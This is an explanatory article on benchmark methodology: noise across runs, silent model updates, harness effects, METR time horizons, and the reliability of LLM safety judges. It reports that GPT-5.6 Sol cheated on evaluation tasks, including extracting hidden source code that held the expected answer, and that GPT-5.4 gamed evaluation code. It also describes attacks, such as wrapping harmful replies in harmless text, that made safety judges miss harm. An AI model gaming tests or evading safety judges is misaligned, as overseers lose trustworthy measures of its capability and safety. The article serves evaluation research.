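Sol lost 3.9 points on IFBench mostly because its formatting was less exact. A program checks whether each reply follows the instructions, using both strict and loose scoring. Strict scoring checks the reply as written, and loose scoring checks it again after removing certain surface features. A reply that ends with the required phrase in bold might therefore fail strict scoring but pass loose scoring.

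Under strict scoring, GPT-5.5 scored 64.6% and Sol 60.7%. Under loose scoring, both scored about 69.7%, differing by 0.04 points. The gap between strict and loose scores was 5.1 points for GPT-5.5 and 9.0 for Sol. Sol satisfied the underlying instructions about as often as GPT-5.5, but more of its replies had surface features that made the strict check fail.

Whether this counts as getting worse depends on how the output is used. Software that expects an exact format will fail on the altered replies, but a person may not notice the difference. The equal loose scores don't show that Sol matches GPT-5.5 on every prompt, because gains and losses can cancel out under loose scoring too, and Xu and Wu classified individual items only by their strict scores.

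In a more extreme case from the 2023 study, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed their tests without editing fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June snapshot had started adding non-program text around the code. When Chen and colleagues removed this text, the share instead rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. In another test, the share of replies that gave an answer in the requested form fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. GPT-4 still put its yes or no in square brackets, as instructed, but now began it with a capital letter.

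### Why one run per item is not enough

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can pass an item on one attempt and fail it on the next. If the probability *p* of passing is the same for two versions, one run of each will still give different results with probability

2 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.9, this is 18%. On a test with 500 such items, about 90 results would differ between the two versions, roughly 45 in each direction, even though *p* was the same for both.

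A single run of each version can also miss a real change. If the new version passes an item 70% of the time and the old one 40%, one run of each shows an improvement 42% of the time (0.6 × 0.7), a decline 12% of the time (0.4 × 0.3), and no difference 46% of the time.

Xu and Wu checked this on their own data by picking one of the 50 attempts at random for each item and model. Of the 457 reliable changes in the nine comparisons, 207 appeared in the right direction, 18 in the wrong direction and 232 not at all. Another 171 items gave different results in the single runs but had not reliably changed. Their significance test could not have detected any of the 457 changes from single runs, and it detected none. When one run passes and the other fails, the pass must belong to one of the two versions, so chance alone would always produce a split this uneven.

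Noise affects total scores less because some of it averages out, but with a few hundred items it can still make them misleading. On IFBench, the single runs would have shown a gain of 7.7 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, whereas 50 runs showed a gain of 1.9. From GPT-5.4 to Sol, the single runs would have shown a gain of 0.3 points instead of the 2.0-point loss found with 50 runs.

Small experiments on silent updates are hard to interpret. Chishti and colleagues found that database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed all their tests one day and failed one the next, and they suspect a change in the serving infrastructure. Chance is at least as plausible an explanation, because they ran each prompt only three to five times. If a model writes correct code 80% of the time, it will pass all five runs about a third of the time.

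The simplest safeguard is to run the same version twice and compare the answers. When Chen and colleagues did this with opinion questions, GPT-3.5's March snapshot changed 2.8% of its answers between runs, and the June snapshot changed 7.0%. Between the two snapshots, 27% of the answers changed, so noise explains only a small part of the difference. They set the model's temperature, which controls how random its choices are, close to zero. At a higher temperature, the same snapshot's answers would probably have varied more between runs.

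Even 50 runs per item are too few to detect rare failures. If the old version refuses a harmful request in all 50 attempts and the new version answers it in 5, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 5.6%, just above the usual 5% limit. The 10-point difference is also well below Xu and Wu's 20-point threshold. Their procedure would not flag the item, although one harmful answer in ten attempts could be a serious problem.

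### Watching a model for silent changes

Repeating a benchmark many times a day to catch unannounced changes would be expensive. Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper signal in the probabilities for a model's first token (a word or part of a word). Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the reply.

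The method sends the prompt "x" several times, asks for a reply of one token, and records these log-probabilities. Later it does the same again. For each of the *n* tokens that appear, it averages the log-probabilities before and after, and then calculates

S = (1/*n*) × [ |before₁ − after₁| + … + |before*ₙ* − after*ₙ*| ]

If three tokens averaged −0.5, −1.5 and −3.0 before, and −0.6, −1.3 and −3.3 after, S is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3)/3 = 0.2. S is rarely zero even when nothing has changed, because the numbers depend slightly on the hardware and on which other requests the computer processes at the same time. The method therefore pools all the measurements, splits them at random many times, and checks how often a random split gives an S at least as large as the observed one.

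To test how sensitive the log-probability method is, the researchers made 58 altered copies of each of five small open models, for example by training them a little further or deleting some of their weights. The method reliably detected when about 0.1% of the weights had been deleted, while a test with 100 algebra questions from MMLU needed about 6% to be deleted. Across all kinds of alteration, the two methods were closer, with an AUC of 0.915 for log-probabilities and 0.878 for the algebra questions, and their intervals overlapped. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with log-probabilities and $332 with the algebra questions.

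Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints (each one provider's service for one model) every hour for more than four months. They used a deliberately high threshold and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. Many people use such models through a hosting company, which chooses the software and the numerical precision.

Companies that host open models accounted for most of the changes, partly because they ran most of the endpoints and partly because their endpoints changed more often. On the endpoints of OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure, the researchers found 3 changes in about 11 years of combined observation, none of them at OpenAI. On those of the other seven providers, they found 34 in about 31 years, or roughly one per endpoint per year. No provider confirmed a specific change, although Nebius said that it makes changes regularly.

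A detected change does not necessarily affect a benchmark score. For example, the probability of the most likely first token can drop from 62% to 60% without changing which token is most likely or the answers to a multiple-choice test. A detected change could also come from new hardware rather than new weights, and one of the 37 changes was probably a superficial difference in how the provider converted tokens into text.

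The method could also miss changes that matter, such as a provider making replies shorter without affecting how they begin, or adding a separate filter that blocks harmful replies after the model has written them. It also needs log-probabilities, which only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to model APIs, returned. It is most useful for showing when a proper test is worth repeating.

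### A month of chatbot judgements

Most people use chatbots through an app or website, where they usually can't pin a snapshot or see log-probabilities. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) measured drift under these conditions. Five chatbot configurations rated the long-term effects of 40 actions by US presidents on a scale from −5 to +5, twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026. They also rated 15 hypothetical reforms. The five configurations were Mistral's chatbot, Gemini Flash, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings.

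Two ratings of an action by the same configuration on the same day differed by an average of 0.27 to 0.39 points, or 0.55 for Mistral. Ratings from consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points. Vasilyev changed the order of the actions every day but kept it the same within each day. He considers the new order the most likely cause of the further difference, though the design can't fully separate it from daily drift. After that, the differences grew by only 0.06 to 0.14 points over the following 24 days, except for Mistral. Ratings by chatbots from different companies differed more, by 0.67 to 0.88 points.

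Most of the apparently steady drift in Mistral's ratings came from a single change on day 15, when the company moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its product. The ratings became milder, and average confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 on a five-point scale. A sudden change like this looks gradual on a plot of the average difference between ratings against the number of days between them, because longer gaps are more likely to span the change. Over the month, 3% of pairs of days that are one day apart span it, compared with 20% of pairs five days apart and 93% of pairs fifteen days apart.

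On six days, Sonnet 5 gave August 2026 as the date its knowledge ended, instead of its usual January. On those days, its comments were also about 16% longer and it rated the reforms as less beneficial. A model's statements about itself are unreliable, but because its writing and ratings changed too, Vasilyev suspects that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration under the same name.

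Opus 5 was more neutral on five days between 15 and 21 September. At the higher effort setting, it rated about 14% of actions exactly zero on those days, compared with 2.5% on the other days before 22 September. Vasilyev picked out these five days after seeing the data, which exaggerates the contrast. He therefore also compared all the days before 22 September, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5, with all those from then on, and 11 of 12 measures still differed significantly.

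The questions have no agreed answers, so it is unclear whether Opus 5 would also have scored differently on a mathematics test during those days. But anyone who had measured its political judgements on 18 September and again a week later would have found a clear shift, even though the model name, the published system prompt and the knowledge cutoff it gave when asked were all unchanged.

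## What if the harness, scoring rule or benchmark edition changes too?

Xu and Wu could compare versions by changing only the model name, because each of their questions needed a single reply. This is rarely possible with agents, which work through a task in many steps and depend heavily on the harness. Developers keep rewriting the harness to suit their newest models.

The harness can change along with the model, as it did in GDPx, a test of professional tasks that the research firm SemiAnalysis published in November 2026. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, SemiAnalysis ran each model in its own company's harness where possible, so Claude Opus 5.5 ran in Claude Code, GPT-6 Astra in Codex and Gemini 4 Carbon in Antigravity. In *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026) describe how tools, the interface and automatic routing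 between models became part of what people use over the course of OpenAI's releases, which makes it harder to compare one model with another.

### The crossed design

Newer models usually run in newer harnesses, as in the METR data that Meng and colleagues analysed, so published results tend to leave out older models in newer harnesses and newer models in older ones.

| | Old harness | New harness |
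|---|---|---|
| Old model | A: known from the old model's launch | B: rarely measured |
| New model | C: rarely measured | D: known from the new model's launch |

Suppose A is 40% and D is 60%. If C is 58%, the new model gains 18 points without the new harness, but if C is 42%, it gains only two. A and D are the same either way, so no statistical adjustment of those two numbers can distinguish the two cases.

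A crossed design measures all four combinations of model and harness. Switching to the new harness changes the old model's score by B − A points and the new model's by D − C. The difference between these changes, (D − C) − (B − A), is the interaction. If it is zero, the new model's lead is the same in either harness. Otherwise, the size of the lead depends on the harness.

*MedicalHarness* (2026) extends this to any number of models and harnesses by splitting each score into parts:

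score = μ + α*ₘ* + β*ₕ* + γ*ₘₕ* + ε

Here μ is the overall average, α the effect of the model, β the effect of the harness, γ their interaction, and ε the variation between repeated runs. Researchers can separate γ from ε only if they run each combination more than once.

### GPT-6 Astra with and without its memory

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A model must work out the rules and the goal by playing, and is scored on how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses in September 2026. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary. ARC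 Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported how the same two features affected an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. These results nearly complete the two-by-two table.

| | Standard harness | Retained reasoning and compaction |
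|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% (semi-private games); 13.3% (public games) | 38.3% (public games) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% (semi-private games) | 99.9% (semi-private games) |

ARC Prize does not publish the semi-private games, although it has to send them to a company's servers to test its models.

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, a gain of 92.1 points, although Astra used the Provider Adapter and Sol used the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage made this mistake. With both models in the Standard harness, the gain is 54.9 points, which is still very large. The other 37.2 points come from switching Astra to the Provider Adapter.

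The interaction can't be determined from these figures, because OpenAI measured Sol's 38.3% on different games. ARC Prize expects models to score higher on the semi-private games than on the public ones, but Sol scored lower, so there is no obvious way to convert one figure into the other. Astra's 99.9% is also near the top of the scale, which limits how much the Provider Adapter could add.

The harness also affects how much scores vary with reasoning effort. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. Its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the Standard harness, but only from 96.7% (at the "none" setting) to 99.9% in the Provider Adapter.

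ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure because every provider's models get the same interface and information. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions, deciding for itself what to write down. Another advantage of the Standard harness is that it still separates the models. Strands Agents claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in the agent harness it develops, compared with an official 30.16%. This is a developer's claim about its own product, but if it is right, Astra's 99.9% is no evidence that Astra is better than Opus 5, while their Standard scores do show a difference. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, so the leading models are now almost tied.

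The case for the Provider Adapter is that it is closer to how people use the model. OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning throughout a task, and runs them that way in ChatGPT and Codex. The official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Human players remember their reasoning from the previous move, so a comparison with people arguably needs the Provider Adapter too. OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but any developer can turn on the same settings.

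According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet distinguishes settings available to all API users from harnesses made for the benchmark. He accepts the use of such settings if testers report them and the cost. The website Noqta describes an ARC Prize test that shows the danger of custom harnesses. Using a harness that developers had tuned to particular public games, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize now labels the two kinds of result and reports them separately. The 62.7% score is the right one for comparing Astra with Sol, while the 99.9% score is the right one for estimating what a developer could get from Astra on games like these.

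### How much do harnesses usually matter?

ARC-AGI-3 is probably an extreme case, because its games depend heavily on remembering earlier moves. *ShellBench* (2026) ran eleven models in five harnesses on everyday tasks and compared each score with the same model's average across harnesses. The standard deviation of these differences was 1.4 points in the OpenClaw harness and 4.7 in Claude Code. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 53.2% in Claude Code, 8.2 points below its average. *OfficePrism* (2026) tested office work with ten models and five harnesses. The median gap between a model's scores in its best and worst harnesses was 8.6 points, and the largest was 15.4.

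Two studies seem to disagree about whether the model or the harness matters more. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared eight models and four harnesses across many benchmarks. The estimated effects of the models spanned 45.1 points, about five times the 8.7-point range for harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) ran three models in each of three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and found that the variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models.

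The choice of models explains much of this disagreement. Those variances correspond to standard deviations of about 4.3 points for harnesses and 1.5 points for models, so the three models were almost equally good. In absolute terms, the harness effects in the two studies are similar. A new harness will therefore seldom move a weak model above a much stronger one, but it can easily reorder models a few points apart. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents*, the order of two models reversed in six of the nine comparisons. That count alone is weak evidence, because chance would reverse about half of the comparisons between equally good models.

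Some apparent harness effects may also be noise. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons ran each combination of model and harness only once or twice. One of those comparisons reported a gap of 4.9 points between the best and worst harness. If repeated runs of the same combination vary with a standard deviation of two points, five equally good harnesses would show an average gap of 4.7 points by chance.

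The same paper cites Thangarajah and colleagues (2026), who found that models fine-tuned on records of work in one harness lost up to 29 points in another, while base models varied far less. This complicates the like-for-like comparison. If the developer trained a new model for a new harness, testing it in the old one puts it at a disadvantage that its predecessor did not have.

Averages can hide such effects. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that the Kimi model in the Codex harness did worse than its baseline on a set of programming tasks but better on another benchmark. Stronger models don't reliably avoid the problem either. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks. Models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses when passing required only 80% of full marks (the rank correlation between score and variation was −0.73), but not when it required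 full marks (+0.16).

### When the treatment of cheating decides the result

A scoring rule can stay the same and become decisive because the models behave differently. METR summarises an agent's ability as its 50% time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR fits a curve of this form to the agent's results on tasks of many lengths:

logit p = β × (log₂ H − log₂ t)

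Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, H is the horizon, and β is how steeply success falls each time the task length doubles.

METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, including exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated in the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

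| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considers none of these measurements robust. The last also far exceeds the task lengths for which METR trusts its tests.

The rule came to matter so much because it has a larger effect when models cheat more often. Let *s* be the share of attempts that succeed honestly and *c* the share that involve cheating. The success rate is *s* if cheating counts as failure, *s*/(1 − *c*) if METR discards those attempts, and *s* + *c* if they count as successes. Suppose one model succeeds honestly in 64% of attempts at 16-hour tasks and cheats in 1%. Its success rate is 64% or 65%, depending on the rule. If another model succeeds honestly in 45% and cheats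 in 20%, its rate is 45%, 56% or 65%, respectively.

The time horizon magnifies this difference because it is on a logarithmic scale. If β = 0.5 and the curve passes through these success rates at 16 hours, the first model's horizon is 36 to 38 hours under every rule. The second model's is 12, 23 or 38 hours depending on the rule, a threefold range.

Each of the three rules can bias the result. Counting cheating as success credits a model with work it did not do. Counting it as failure can understate ability, since a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Understating ability is the riskier error in a test of dangerous capabilities. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. It can also inflate the horizon if a model cheats mostly on tasks it would otherwise have failed.

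The choice of scoring rule made less difference for the earlier GPT-5.4 than for Sol. *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news item by Smith, gives 5.7 hours for GPT-5.4 under the standard rule and 13 hours if exploits count. The scores differ by a factor of about two, compared with more than 20 for Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts Sol's 11.3 hours roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, but this ranking also depends on the rule. METR instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. It also believes that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so a new harness could change the result even under the same scoring rule.

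### Output limits and answer extraction

Less obvious settings, such as the limit on how many tokens a model may write, can also have large effects. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested the small open model Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K and changed only this limit. With a limit of 8 tokens, the model scored 0.08% because every reply was cut off. It scored 51.6% with 256 tokens, 92.0% with 512 and 93.2% with 1,024, when only 0.2% of replies reached the limit.

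Models that reason at length before answering need a higher limit. When Verma switched on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode and kept a limit of 256 tokens, the reasoning used up the entire allowance and accuracy was 8.4%. The share of replies that reached the limit was 100%, which is a sign that the gap between this score and the 51.6% isn't evidence that reasoning makes the model worse at arithmetic. A generous limit also uses few extra tokens on these problems. In a separate series of runs without reasoning mode, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens increased the average reply from 290 to 293 tokens and left accuracy practically unchanged.

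A script has to find the answer in each reply. Verma saved one set of replies and applied three extraction rules. Taking the last number gave 90.4%, and taking the number after a fixed marker gave 87.9%. Looking for phrases such as "final answer" or an equals sign gave 54.6%, because that rule often picked up intermediate steps. The strict and loose scoring of IFBench was a milder case of the same problem.

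On multiple-choice tests, the tester can let the model write an answer or compare the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters. Verma found that this choice changed the MMLU score of Qwen3-14B by 56 points, of Llama-3.1-8B by 12.6 and of Mistral-7B by only 1.6. The probability method used the first position of the reply, where Qwen's chat format did not reliably put the letter. A tester who had checked the method only on Mistral would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

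### When can old scores be recomputed?

Benchmark developers also correct their tests. In March 2026, METR published *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* and made a correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. If horizons double every four months, a 20% reduction equals about 1.3 months of progress. Comparing an old model's uncorrected figure with a new model's corrected one would understate the improvement by up to that much.

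Whether someone can bring an old score up to date depends on what changed and what the testers kept.

| Change | What it takes to update the old score |
|---|---|
| A different curve or average for the same results | The record of passes and failures on each task |
| Fewer items | The same record |
| A corrected answer key, another extraction rule or another treatment of cheating | The saved replies or transcripts, and a grader that can read them |
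| New wording, new tasks, a higher output limit or a new harness | New runs of the old model |

A tester can cut saved replies short to imitate a lower output limit, but cannot imitate a higher one, because that would require text the model never wrote. Nor can the tester use old transcripts to work out how the model would score in a new harness, because it might have taken different steps from the start.

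Rerunning models is expensive, so developers often rerun only some of them. According to Meng and colleagues, the first edition of METR's time-horizon data covers about 33 models, and the next edition repeats only about 20 of them. The models in both editions can help link the two sets of scores, but the rest of the first edition's models have results only from the older tasks.

In June 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI made a larger revision to FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced the hardest tier from 50 problems to 43. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the best score on the original tier was about 5% at its launch in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised tier.

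These percentages come from different tests, but we can estimate how much the revision could matter. A score of 5% is two or three problems out of 50. If the hardest tier had the same share of errors as the whole collection, about 21 of its problems were faulty. If the old model had solved all 21, the old answer key had marked all those answers wrong, and all 21 stayed in the revised set, the model would score at most 24 out of 43, or 56%. Even under these implausibly generous assumptions, the corrections account for only about half of the rise.

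## Does a grader checked on one model's answers work on another's?

A script usually can't check whether a long reply to a harmful request would actually help someone, so many safety benchmarks use a judge, a language model that reads each reply and marks it as harmful or harmless. To validate a judge, its developers ask people to label a sample of replies, run the judge on the same sample and count how often the judge agrees with them. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) notes, for instance, that HarmBench's developers first checked their judge on 600 labelled samples.

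*PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for when a fixed judge agrees less with people because the cases it grades have changed, as they can when a new model writes the replies. If nearly all the harmless replies in the sample used to check the judge were short refusals, the judge can do well by treating long, detailed replies as harmful. It will then misjudge a model that explains at length why it is declining. The opposite error can occur if a model surrounds dangerous instructions with warnings and the judge mistakes the warnings for a refusal. Some attacks also make models produce garbled text, which may be unlike anything in the sample.

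### What different error rates do to a score

Two numbers describe how well a judge detects harmful replies. Its sensitivity is the share of truly harmful replies that it marks as harmful, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless replies that it marks as harmful. Together they determine the score:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose two models each give a harmful reply 10% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of those replies from either model. The second model discusses dangerous topics at length before declining, so the judge wrongly flags more of its harmless replies.

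| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 5% | 25% |
| Harmful replies marked harmful | 0.90 × 10% = 9% | 0.90 × 10% = 9% |
| Harmless replies marked harmful | 0.05 × 90% = 4.5% | 0.25 × 90% = 22.5% |
| Observed rate | 13.5% | 31.5% |

The second model looks more than twice as dangerous, although the two are equally safe. If the error rates are known, solving the equation for the true rate removes the distortion:

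true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language-model graders. With the second model's own error rates, it gives (31.5 − 25)/(90 − 25), the correct 10%. With the first model's error rates, it gives (31.5 − 5)/(90 − 5), or about 31%. That is almost the same as the uncorrected 31.5%, but a reader may trust it more because it has been corrected.

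Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the new model gives harmful replies more or less often than the old one, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. They justify this assumption by noting that testers use the same judge and prompt throughout. But the error rates also depend on the replies, and the paper mentions length and style as possible influences. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) made the same assumption. Its judge decided whether two peer-review comments were similar, and the researchers estimated the judge's error rates on 164 pairs chosen around AI-written reviews. They also applied those rates to pairs of human-written comments, which they called "a plausible but untested assumption".

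### A correction that made the error worse

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested the assumption on questions from MMLU-Pro, which has an answer key. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions, and a judge read each model's reasoning, without the final answer letter, and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Fiedler used a third of the questions to estimate the judge's error rates and the rest to compare the two models.

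In biology, a judge built on Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. It also accepted 60.5% of Qwen's wrong answers and 65.2% of Gemma's. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but appeared 12.7 points less accurate in the judge's raw verdicts. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores using the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers, Gemma appeared 33.0 points less accurate, with a 95% interval of 19.4 to 49.3.

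The formula divides by the difference between the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate, which was only about 38 points for Qwen, so any mismatch is multiplied by about 2.6. The judge accepted 69.9% of Gemma's answers. Correcting that figure with Qwen's error rates gives an estimate of about 24%, but Gemma's true accuracy was 76.6%. If a judge guesses, its sensitivity and false-positive rate are equal, and the formula would divide by zero. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore requires a judge that does better than chance.

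Even with Gemma's own error rates, the judge's scores did not show which model was better. The estimated difference was close to zero, and the interval ran from 63.5 points in Qwen's favour to 52.8 in Gemma's. A different method starts from the human-labelled answers of each model and uses the judge only to refine the estimate. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 excluded the true difference of 4.8.

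On the mathematics questions, the two models were practically equal, and the judge's error rates did not differ significantly between them. Yet correcting the scores with Qwen's error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Finding no significant difference in error rates is therefore not enough to justify using one model's rates for the other.

Fiedler's judges probably did worse than judges that see complete replies. When a model picks the right letter but reasons too briefly, a judge that finds the reasoning insufficient is marked wrong because the answer counts as correct. Still, this is a realistic example of how differences in the way two models write can change a judge's error rates.

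### Changing only the style

Eiras and colleagues changed the style of replies while keeping the content fixed. They took 100 human-labelled replies, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as bullet points, as a news report and as a story. New human labels matched the original ones in at least 99% of cases, so the rewriting had not changed how harmful the replies were. Four judges then graded every version. The table shows the false-negative rate, the share of harmful replies that each judge marked as safe.

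| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's judge | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

The largest rise was 0.24, for HarmBench's judge on stories. It missed 18 of 50 harmful replies instead of 6, which is hard to attribute to chance. WildGuard's rise from one miss to six is less certain, because if only those five verdicts changed, all five would change in the same direction by chance about 6% of the time.

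HarmBench's judge also had a lower false-alarm rate on stories (14%, compared with 22% in the original style), so both changes lower the rate of harmful replies it reports. For a model that gives harmful replies 10% of the time, the judge would report 28.6% with the original style and 19.0% with the story style. A developer might therefore conclude that a new model was safer when only its writing style had changed.

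Length can also matter. WildGuard had been the most accurate judge on the original replies, but it missed all 50 harmful ones when Eiras and colleagues placed harmless text before and after the replies. HarmBench's judge missed no more than before in that test, but it missed 94% when a long enough harmless passage followed the reply. The researchers designed these additions to fool a judge, so the results show that such failures are possible but are weak evidence of how often they happen with ordinary replies. Even so, the judge with the best validation result can be the worst on a different kind of text.

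### Are safety judges no better than a coin flip?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is the largest study of how well judges work on different models under attack. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to four open-weight models: Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-27B and Qwen-3-32B. They left some requests unchanged and altered others with automated attacks, which search for wording that gets past a model's refusals. People rated about 6,600 replies from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and replies rated 3 or higher counted as harmful. The researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of four judges, including HarmBench's judge and LlamaGuard-3.

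Many judges scored close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing, on a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the replies. On plain requests, HarmBench's judge correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies and 58% of Gemma-27B's. On average, smaller models' replies were slightly harder to judge. The 13-point gap is only moderate evidence by itself, because the paper presents it as a striking example and the selection averages about 137 replies for each combination of model and attack. A gap between two groups of that size has a standard error of about six points.

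The paper concludes that judges perform "only slightly better than a random coin-flip" in adversarial safety evaluations. But people labelled only replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had marked as harmful. The researchers did this to save money, since most attacks fail and most replies are plain refusals that any judge would recognise. As a result, every harmless reply in the data was one that StrongREJECT had wrongly marked as harmful. Benchmark developers who keep only the questions that a model fails create the same problem.

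Suppose, as an invented example, that a model gives 1,000 replies, 100 of them harmful, and StrongREJECT flags 90 harmful and 90 harmless ones. If a second judge is right about 55% of those 180 replies and 97% of the other 820, its accuracy is 89% overall but close to chance on the flagged replies. The real judges' accuracy on all replies is unknown, but HarmBench's judge and LLaMA Guard 3 scored 83% and 92% on the original replies that Eiras and colleagues used, which were also half harmful.

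The result still matters because the flagged replies make up the reported attack success rate. If most of them are harmless, the rate is far too high. But the paper's figures for this are inconsistent. It reports 1,437 harmful replies as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but those counts give 22% harmful and 78% harmless. Since the paper also reports that higher harm ratings were rarer, the counts are probably right and the percentages swapped. StrongREJECT would then have been wrong about nearly four out of five replies it flagged. The paper also gives the number of labels as both 6,642 and 6,442 (the two labelling rounds add up to 6,642), and the judges' average accuracy as both 57% and 53%. The researchers have published the data, so others can recount.

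Some of the disagreement may also come from different definitions. The labellers rated whether a model complied, even if its instructions would not work, so a judge built to detect useful instructions would sometimes disagree with them even when it made no mistake.

### Can the errors be fixed?

Fresh human labels for each new model are the most reliable remedy, because they measure the judge's error rates on that model's replies. The labels must cover enough harmful and enough harmless replies. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) corrected a judge that checked whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the labels included only three titles that did not exist, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. A very safe model poses a similar problem because a random sample of its replies contains few harmful ones from which to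 estimate sensitivity. Labellers should also not see the judge's verdict. The form in the recommender study displayed it, which may have pulled the labels towards the judge's verdicts.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a correction that needs labels only for flagged replies. It multiplies the observed rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are truly harmful. The two invented models have observed rates of 13.5% and 31.5%, and the judge's precision is 67% (9/13.5) on the first and 29% (9/31.5) on the second. The corrected rate is 9% for both, so they look equally safe again. The 9% is one percentage point too low because the correction ignores harmful replies that the judge missed.

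A grader's precision transfers even less well between models than its error rates do. Applying the first model's precision of 67% to the second model gives an estimated harmful-reply rate of 21%, twice the true rate. Precision also depends on how often a model gives harmful replies, so it can change even if the grader's error rates stay the same. A grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% has a precision of 67% on a model that gives harmful replies 10% of the time, but only 27% on one that does so 2% of the time.

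Correcting for the judge's precision can reverse a comparison between attacks. Testers usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of the replies, so an attack that makes many attempts has more chances of a false alarm. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 100 harmless replies 63% of the time. In one comparison on Gemma-3-1B, an attack based on repeated attempts had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request before concluding that an attack worked.

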